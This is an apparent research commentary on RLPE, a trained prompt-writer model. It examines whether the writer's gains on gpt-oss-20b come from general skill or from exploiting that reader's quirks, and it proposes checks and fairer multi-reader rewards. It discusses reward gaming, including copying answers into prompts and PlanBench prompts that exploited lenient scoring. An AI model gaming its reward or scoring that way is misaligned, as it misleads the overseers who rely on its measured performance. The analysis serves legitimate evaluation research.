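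Singhal and colleagues trained a separate writer for each of three benchmarks. The results for other readers come from Enigmata, a collection that includes grid puzzles, ciphers and arithmetic games. In the no-text baseline, the reader gets only the question, which already states the required answer format. After training, the writer produced ten prompts from ten new sets of records, and the researchers scored each prompt on 565 test puzzles.

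With these prompts, gpt-oss-20b solved 51.6% of the puzzles on average, a gain of 16.8 points over its baseline of 34.8%. Prompts from the same 9B model before training gained only 5.5 points. Prompts from two much larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, brought gpt-oss-20b to 44.8% and 41.4%. The test puzzles were new, so the writer can't have produced its gain by copying answers from the records into the prompt, which the training reward would have allowed.

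The researchers then tried five other readers.

| Reader | Reasoning setting | Average gain from ten prompts, in points |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (first reader) | Low | +16.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Low | +12.3 |
| gpt-5-nano | Low | +1.2 |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | Up to 32,000 tokens | −1.7 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | Low | −2.7 |
| gemma-4-26b | Low | −3.4 |

The two gpt-oss models gained a lot, and the other four gained little or got worse. Singhal and colleagues conclude that the learned ability is "general, not narrowly tuned to its training setup", though they acknowledge that the gains on some new readers were limited. Someone who treats a failed transfer as proof of exploitation would conclude nearly the opposite, that training had taught the writer to exploit gpt-oss models.

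They also offer other evidence of a general skill. The trained writers beat the untrained one on JustLogic, a deduction test not used in training, and the Enigmata writer was better than the large models at revising other prompts. But gpt-oss-20b was the reader in both experiments, so the results could come either from a general skill or from exploiting a quirk of that model that carries over to new tasks.

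### The first five checks on RLPE

The first check is whether the failures are real. If each reader attempted the 565 puzzles once without a prompt, its baseline has a standard error of at most 2.1 points. Variation among the ten prompts gives their average a standard error of perhaps 1.5 points, judging by how widely gpt-5-nano's scores seem to have varied, so the combined standard error is about 2.6 points. The upper end of the 90% confidence interval is then about 5.5 points for gpt-5-nano and between 1 and 3 points for the other three readers. With a margin of 5 points, those three had no meaningful gain, but gpt-5-nano's interval extends slightly too high to conclude the same. The three readers' losses are not clearly different from zero.

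Singhal and colleagues also report the best of the ten prompts, which gained 8.5 points on gpt-5-nano and 2.8 on gemma-4-26b. Picking the best of ten inflates these figures. Even if all ten prompts were equally good, random error of about 2 points in each score would put the best one about 3 points above the average. The best prompt for gpt-5-nano was 7.3 points above the average, so some of its prompts probably did help. Scoring the winning prompt again on new puzzles would show how much of the 8.5 points was luck.

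Scores alone can't show whether the prompts arrived intact. Every prompt here could use both a system prompt and a template, so the investigator should also try the same words in the user's message alone.

To check headroom, the investigator needs each reader's baseline. The paper plots the baselines on a chart but gives no figures for the five new readers. The first reader had plenty of room to improve, since its baseline was 65 points below a perfect score. The 8.5-point gain from gpt-5-nano's best prompt suggests that it also had some room. Claude-haiku-4-5 and gpt-5.4-nano had losses, and the text reports no best score for either, so the investigator would have to read their baselines from the chart.

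A more useful measure of the room for improvement would be how much other writers' prompts raise the same readers' scores. If prompts from the untrained writer, or from Claude Opus 5, also fail to raise gemma-4-26b's score, then prompts of this kind may do little for that reader on these puzzles, and training would not have made the writer worse at helping it.

Each puzzle states its own rules and the prompt has to work for all of them, so the prompt can mainly offer advice on how to solve puzzles and present answers. In this case, a reader has prior knowledge of the content if it follows that advice without being told.

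Some of the 16.8 points may also come from format, because for most of the puzzles the scoring program reads only the last code block in the reply. If gpt-oss-20b sometimes solves a puzzle but puts the answer elsewhere, a reminder about format would raise its score and do nothing for a reader that follows the format anyway. Such effects can be large. When Singh changed only the rule for extracting answers from one model's replies to mathematics problems, the model's measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. Counting the replies that the program couldn't read, with and without the prompt, would show how much of the 16.8 points comes from format.

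### A writing habit instead of a text

A more basic difficulty is that the five new readers did not receive the prompts that had helped gpt-oss-20b. The writer instead read each new reader's records and wrote ten new prompts for that reader. The experiment therefore tests whether a way of writing transfers and gives no direct evidence about whether any particular text does.

A text fitted to gpt-oss-20b might fail with other models because nobody adapted it, but here the writer had the chance to adapt. If it failed, it either wrote much the same advice whatever the records contained, misread the mistakes of unfamiliar models, or identified mistakes that no prompt could fix. Likewise, its success with gpt-oss-120b may have required different prompts from the ones that worked for gpt-oss-20b.

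The training data probably strengthened any habit suited to the first reader. Singhal and colleagues removed training questions that seemed insensitive to prompts. They ran gpt-oss-20b on each question five or six times with strong prompts and as often with weak ones, and kept the question only if the strong prompts did better. This removed up to half the questions on some benchmarks. In the remaining questions, a prompt could change gpt-oss-20b's result, and filtering with another reader might have kept a quite different set. They didn't filter the test puzzles, so the filter doesn't inflate the 16.8 points, but it does concentrate the writer's training on the mistakes gpt-oss-20b makes that a better prompt can fix.

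### Does the prompt supply missing effort?

The paper prints one prompt in full. The writer for a different benchmark, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, produced it during training. The prompt forbids guessing and words such as "probably", requires every step of a calculation, asks for a check before the answer, and tells the reader not to lower its effort on complex problems. It suggests a hypothesis, though it can't show what the Enigmata prompts contained.

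At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b may often stop early and guess, in which case advice to finish the calculation would address a real weakness. This is plausible because Singhal and colleagues chose benchmarks on which gpt-oss-20b's accuracy rose by roughly 10 to 15 points or more when they increased its reasoning effort. A prompt that made the model reason for longer could produce much of the same improvement. The larger gpt-oss model might also tend to stop early, and the other four readers might do so less often or respond differently to the advice.

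The reasoning budgets partly fit this account. claude-haiku-4-5, which had up to 32,000 tokens for thinking, least needed a reminder to work things out. But gpt-5.4-nano and gemma-4-26b also ran at low effort and still lost points on average, so the budget can't be the whole explanation. "Low" may also mean different amounts of reasoning in models from different developers.

The investigator can check the hypothesis against existing records. If it is right, then without the prompt, gpt-oss-20b should guess or give up on many of the puzzles that it solves with the prompt. Readers that rarely give up should gain little from the prompt, and the prompt should help gpt-oss-20b less at higher reasoning effort.

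An exploiting prompt could pass that last test too, if some odd phrase triggers longer reasoning in gpt-oss models. Rewording the prompt can help distinguish the two explanations. If plain advice to complete every step and avoid guessing works as well as the original prompt, the advice explains the gain. If the gain depends on calling the reader an "Advanced Reasoning Engine" or on writing the rules in capitals, the prompt exploits a quirk. A placebo could keep the title and the capitals but replace the advice on reasoning with rules about something else, such as using a formal tone.

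### The verdict, and the runs that could change it

It is unclear whether RLPE's prompts exploit gpt-oss-20b. A quirk shared by related models would produce the split between the gpt-oss family and the rest, but so would a shared weakness. The failures are reasonably well established for three of the four readers, so repeating the experiment with more puzzles would add little.

The most informative missing run is the rewrite and placebo test on gpt-oss-20b. Testing two new versions of each of the ten prompts on 565 puzzles would take 11,300 attempts. That is less than a tenth of the about 128,000 attempts used in each training run, assuming gpt-oss-20b attempted each of the ten questions once per prompt. Writing and auditing the new versions would take additional work.

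A true second-reader test would run the other five readers on the ten prompts written for gpt-oss-20b, unchanged. That would take 28,250 attempts. If gpt-5.4-nano does better with those prompts than with the ones written for it, the writer is probably misreading gpt-5.4-nano's records.

A more direct test of the writer's habit would be to give it gemma-4-26b's records and have it write a prompt for gpt-oss-20b. If gpt-oss-20b still gains about 17 points, the writer hardly depends on the records and has learned one style of prompt that suits this reader. A much smaller gain would mean the writer responds to the particular mistakes in the records.

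The matched third reader would be an open-weight model from another developer that solves about 35% of the puzzles without a prompt and gives up about as often as gpt-oss-20b. If it gained around 15 points, the habit of stopping early would become the leading explanation. Running all the readers at two levels of reasoning effort would help separate the effect of that habit from that of the budget.

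### Rewards that use several readers

Singhal and colleagues suggest training a writer like RLPE's against several readers as a natural extension. Adding readers to the reward could discourage quirks that only one model has, but how a team combines the readers' scores determines what else the reward discourages.

Suppose the reward is the smaller of two readers' gains. The library note, which gave A 55 points and B nothing, would earn zero. A line telling readers to check each answer, worth 2 points to both, would earn 2. The writer would learn to leave out facts that one reader already knows and to fill its texts with advice that helps everyone slightly. A fixed penalty for every failed transfer would encourage the same behavior. In the earlier illustrative figures, where 30% of honest texts fail to transfer, honest texts would receive about three-quarters of the penalties.

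Noise would make a penalty for failure even more unfair. RLPE scores each training prompt on ten questions. If a text raises a second reader's true accuracy by 20 percentage points, by correcting 25% of its answers and making 5% wrong, that reader would still show no gain or a loss on ten questions about one time in six. The penalty should therefore depend on many questions or on the average over many texts.

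A fairer reward would count the second reader only on items it had missed in earlier runs without the text, and would use fresh runs for scoring. If the second reader missed almost none, as B did on the library quiz, the team should drop it from that comparison instead of recording a zero. The reward should penalise losses for the second reader if several models will use the text, but not if only the first reader ever will.

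The team can also target wording directly by having a separate model paraphrase each text before the first reader receives it. The writer would then get little credit for a gain that depends on an exact phrase, but would still get credit for a useful fact, even if no other reader needs it. However, the paraphrasing model might improve a poor text or drop a detail that mattered, and the writer would receive the credit or the blame. Comparing a sample of originals with their paraphrases would show how often that happens.

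Testing a prompt on more readers does not reveal flaws in the scoring. On PlanBench, a set of block-stacking problems, the original scoring accepted plans of any length. Prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 often told the reader to put every block on the table and rebuild from there, and one stated that extra moves were not penalized. When Singhal and colleagues switched to a version that accepts only the shortest plans, with new prompts written for it, these two writers' scores fell by 23.0 and 20.3 points, compared with 15.9 for the trained writer. The advice was accurate under the original rules and could have helped any reader able to follow it, so good transfer would not have revealed the problem.
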